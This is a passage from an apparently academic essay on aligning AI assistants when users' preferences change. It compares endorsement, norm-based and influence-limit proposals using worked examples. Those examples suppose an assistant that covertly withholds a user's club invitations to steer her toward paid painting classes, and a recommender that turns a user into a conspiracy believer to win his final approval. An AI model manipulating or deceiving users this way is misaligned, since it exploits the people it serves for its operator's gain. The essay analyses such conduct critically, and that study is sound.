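Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that a system can sometimes aim at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with better information or more thought. But they argue that this doesn't help when values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. The system therefore can't use more information to choose between them.

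They propose aligning a system with norms that suit its role. For a general assistant, those norms come from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It gives weight to the values behind a request, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

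Developers could train a system on people's judgements of how a good assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already partly does this, since annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would want it for themselves.

This avoids the question of which of Bob's selves to trust, because an assistant that deceives him breaks a norm regardless of what he later thinks of it. But the ideal allows people's values to change only in acceptable ways, so it still needs an account like Ammann's of which changes are acceptable. Someone also has to choose the norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to society as a whole, whose members may be using the same assistants.

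Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine rules for the system with a requirement of endorsement. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but it can use only policies that meet certain constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system must not cause too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events.
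- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must stay close enough to a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not be expected to increase the factual errors that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

They write the endorsement constraint as

$$D_{refl}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{refl}$$

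Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, and $\varepsilon_{refl}$ is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. $D_{refl}$ is high if, at the end, the person would prefer some readily available alternative.

In Bob's ten steps with the conspiracy videos, let $D_{refl}$ be the gap between his final score for what happened and his final score for the best alternative. If the system shows him videos at every step, he becomes a believer and scores the whole period at +1000, the highest possible score, so the gap is zero. If it never shows him a video, the gap is also zero, because natural Bob wanted none. The constraint allows both, whereas the final-reward objective requires the videos.

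But suppose the system shows Bob videos for nine steps and then stops. He returns to his natural state and scores those nine steps at −900, when he would have preferred 0, so the gap is now 900. Once the system has made Bob a believer, it can satisfy the constraint by keeping him one, but letting him recover will break it.

The epistemic integrity constraint would probably rule out the videos if someone can show that the theories are false. It protects people less when a system changes their tastes.

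### When manipulation produces the approval

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general objection that manipulation may taint a person's judgements about her own desires as much as the desires themselves. Checking those judgements with further judgements raises the same question, and so on without end. Philosophers usually reply by adding conditions on how the person reflects or on how she came to be as she is.

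Suppose the company behind the runner's assistant earns a fee for every painting class it fills. In January the runner chooses running over painting on 80% of mornings, and says she wants to keep it that way. The assistant starts showing her the class notice every day and, without telling her, stops passing on invitations from her running club. Her preference for running falls by 5 percentage points a week for 12 weeks, to 20%, and stays there. Without the assistant it would have stayed at 80%. In December she says that she loves painting and wouldn't change anything about her year, so the assistant would pass a test based only on her final preferences.

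**Judging from several points in time.** Requiring her approval in both January and December, as in Pettigrew's test for nudges, would have stopped the assistant from going ahead. It would also have stopped an honest friend from talking her into a class that she came to love. Such a test needs a record of her preferences from before the influence began. Asking more often doesn't necessarily help, because a person whose preferences change slowly may approve of each small step.

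**Limiting the influence.** Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{max}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B$$

Let the distance $d$ be the difference in how often she prefers running, and let the baseline be inaction. If $\delta_{max}$ is 10 points, the assistant breaks the limit in the third week. Kanwal and Tran present $\delta_{max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far her preferences are from the baseline at any time. It would therefore also stop, after 20 weeks, a push of half a point a week. A speed limit of 10 points a week would have let the assistant complete the change.

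How much of the budget $B$ a change uses depends on both its size and how long it lasts. Over a year, her move to painting uses 2,790 point-weeks, while a 60-point shift that lasted two weeks would use 120. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes most, including welcome ones. Both limits also compare averages, which might not change at all if a policy made half of its users love painting and the other half hate it.

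**Setting requirements for the process.** Ammann's standard rules out withholding the invitations, because the runner couldn't correct something she didn't know about. It is unclear whether the standard also rules out showing her the notice every morning if the assistant hides nothing and lets her turn the notice off. She could have stopped the influence at any time, but she may never have realized that she was changing.

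An interviewer with no stake in the company could tell her about the fee and the invitations, pause the notices for a month, and then ask what she thinks. This would detect approval that depends on her not knowing what happened, but not approval that has continued after its original cause is gone. By December, for example, she may have lost touch with the club and come to love painting for its own sake.

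The table compares the original case with two others in which her preferences change by the same amount. In one, the assistant shows the notices but hides nothing. In the other, she asked in January for help taking up painting.

| Check | Invitations withheld | Nothing hidden | Help she asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her approval in December | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Her approval in January and December | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
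| At most 10 points from the inaction baseline | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| She knows about the process and can stop it | Blocks | Unclear | Allows |
| Independent interview after a pause | Reveals the concealment, but she may still approve | Probably allows | Allows |

The limit on influence treats all three cases alike because it ignores the reasons for the change. Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline where that makes sense, such as a human tutor in education. If the baseline were an ordinary art teacher, the help she asked for might fall within the limit, but then the result would depend mostly on which baseline the designer chose. It may be better to use the limit as an alarm, so that a shift of more than 10 points prompts an independent interview. A rule against concealment would apply at all times.

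The endless regress is less of a problem for a designer than for a philosopher. A philosopher who wants to know whether a desire is truly the runner's own may have to trace every influence on her since childhood. The designer mainly needs to know whether this assistant has shaped her answer, and can check this by comparing her answer with those of people who didn't use it.

Her answers can also serve different purposes. If she is angry about the invitations but wants to keep painting, the assistant should help her paint, because that is what she wants now. It should also start passing on the invitations again, and the company should not keep the fee. Her love of painting doesn't justify what the assistant did. Developers should be especially careful not to use her December approval as a training signal, because that would reward the assistant for withholding the invitations.

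### Where reflection ends

All these proposals are harder to apply if careful reflection can lead a person to different conclusions, and Yudkowsky allows that it might. Different reasonable definitions of volition could lead to different stable results or to much the same one. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that people's ideas of who they wish they were differ more widely than their everyday wants, so agreement becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates. Clara's case suggests that the same can happen within one person.

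Even the instruction to imagine someone who "knew more" is ambiguous. In January the runner didn't know what it was like to paint every morning. To model her with that knowledge, the system may have to model months of painting, which could give her a taste for it. If it models her after months at the running club instead, she may become more attached to running. Both versions of her would know more than she did in January, but they might approve of different lives.

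The usual response is to act where the possible conclusions agree and leave the other questions open. Yudkowsky's system would wait for people to decide, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant would stay neutral, and Kanwal and Tran's would preserve the person's options. The runner would probably want to receive her invitations whichever conclusion she reached. But an assistant can't always wait, since it has to either set tomorrow's alarm or leave it off.

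### Asking people to reflect also changes them

Kanwal and Tran describe asking about preferences as an intervention in itself. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the probabilities were the same. Making a choice can also change what people think of the options, especially if their preferences were weak. Reflection may therefore affect people most when they don't yet have a settled view for it to reveal.

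A chatbot that guides the reflection is another influence on it. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even chatbots told not to recommend anything briefly shifted people's priorities. A designer could therefore ask for the final answer some days later, without the chatbot.

Designers can also measure how the questions affect the answers. Suppose 200 people consider the reasons for a new hobby before the reasons against it, and another 200 consider them in the opposite order. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second then endorse the hobby, the difference is 15 points, with a standard error of about 5. The order has clearly affected the answers, and the designer should not treat either figure as what people "really" endorse. If both groups give similar answers, the order probably has little effect, though other influences may remain.

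### What exists so far

Most of this work is still theory. Nobody has built Yudkowsky's system, and he thought it would be hopeless to write it as an ordinary program, because the AI would need general intelligence to extrapolate what people want. He also noted in the essay that parts of it were already out of date. Armstrong's and Ammann's proposals are conceptual. Kanwal and Tran give a formal framework but no experiment. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, how much dissatisfaction and influence to allow, and which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

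Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is the closest to current practice, because developers already train chatbots on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and on written principles. But annotators usually judge one reply or one conversation, so they would find nothing wrong with any single notice about a painting class and wouldn't see the invitations the assistant left out.

There is also little evidence about what people endorse. PRISM-X found that 92% of returning participants still agreed with their old statements about AI, but it didn't ask how they had come to hold those views or whether they approved of the process. A company could study this with the methods it already uses to test products. It could tell a random half of its users how its system had influenced them, then ask all users whether they approved of their current preferences and of how they had acquired them. If approval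 were much lower among the informed users, the company would know that some of the approval it usually measures depends on users not knowing how they were influenced.
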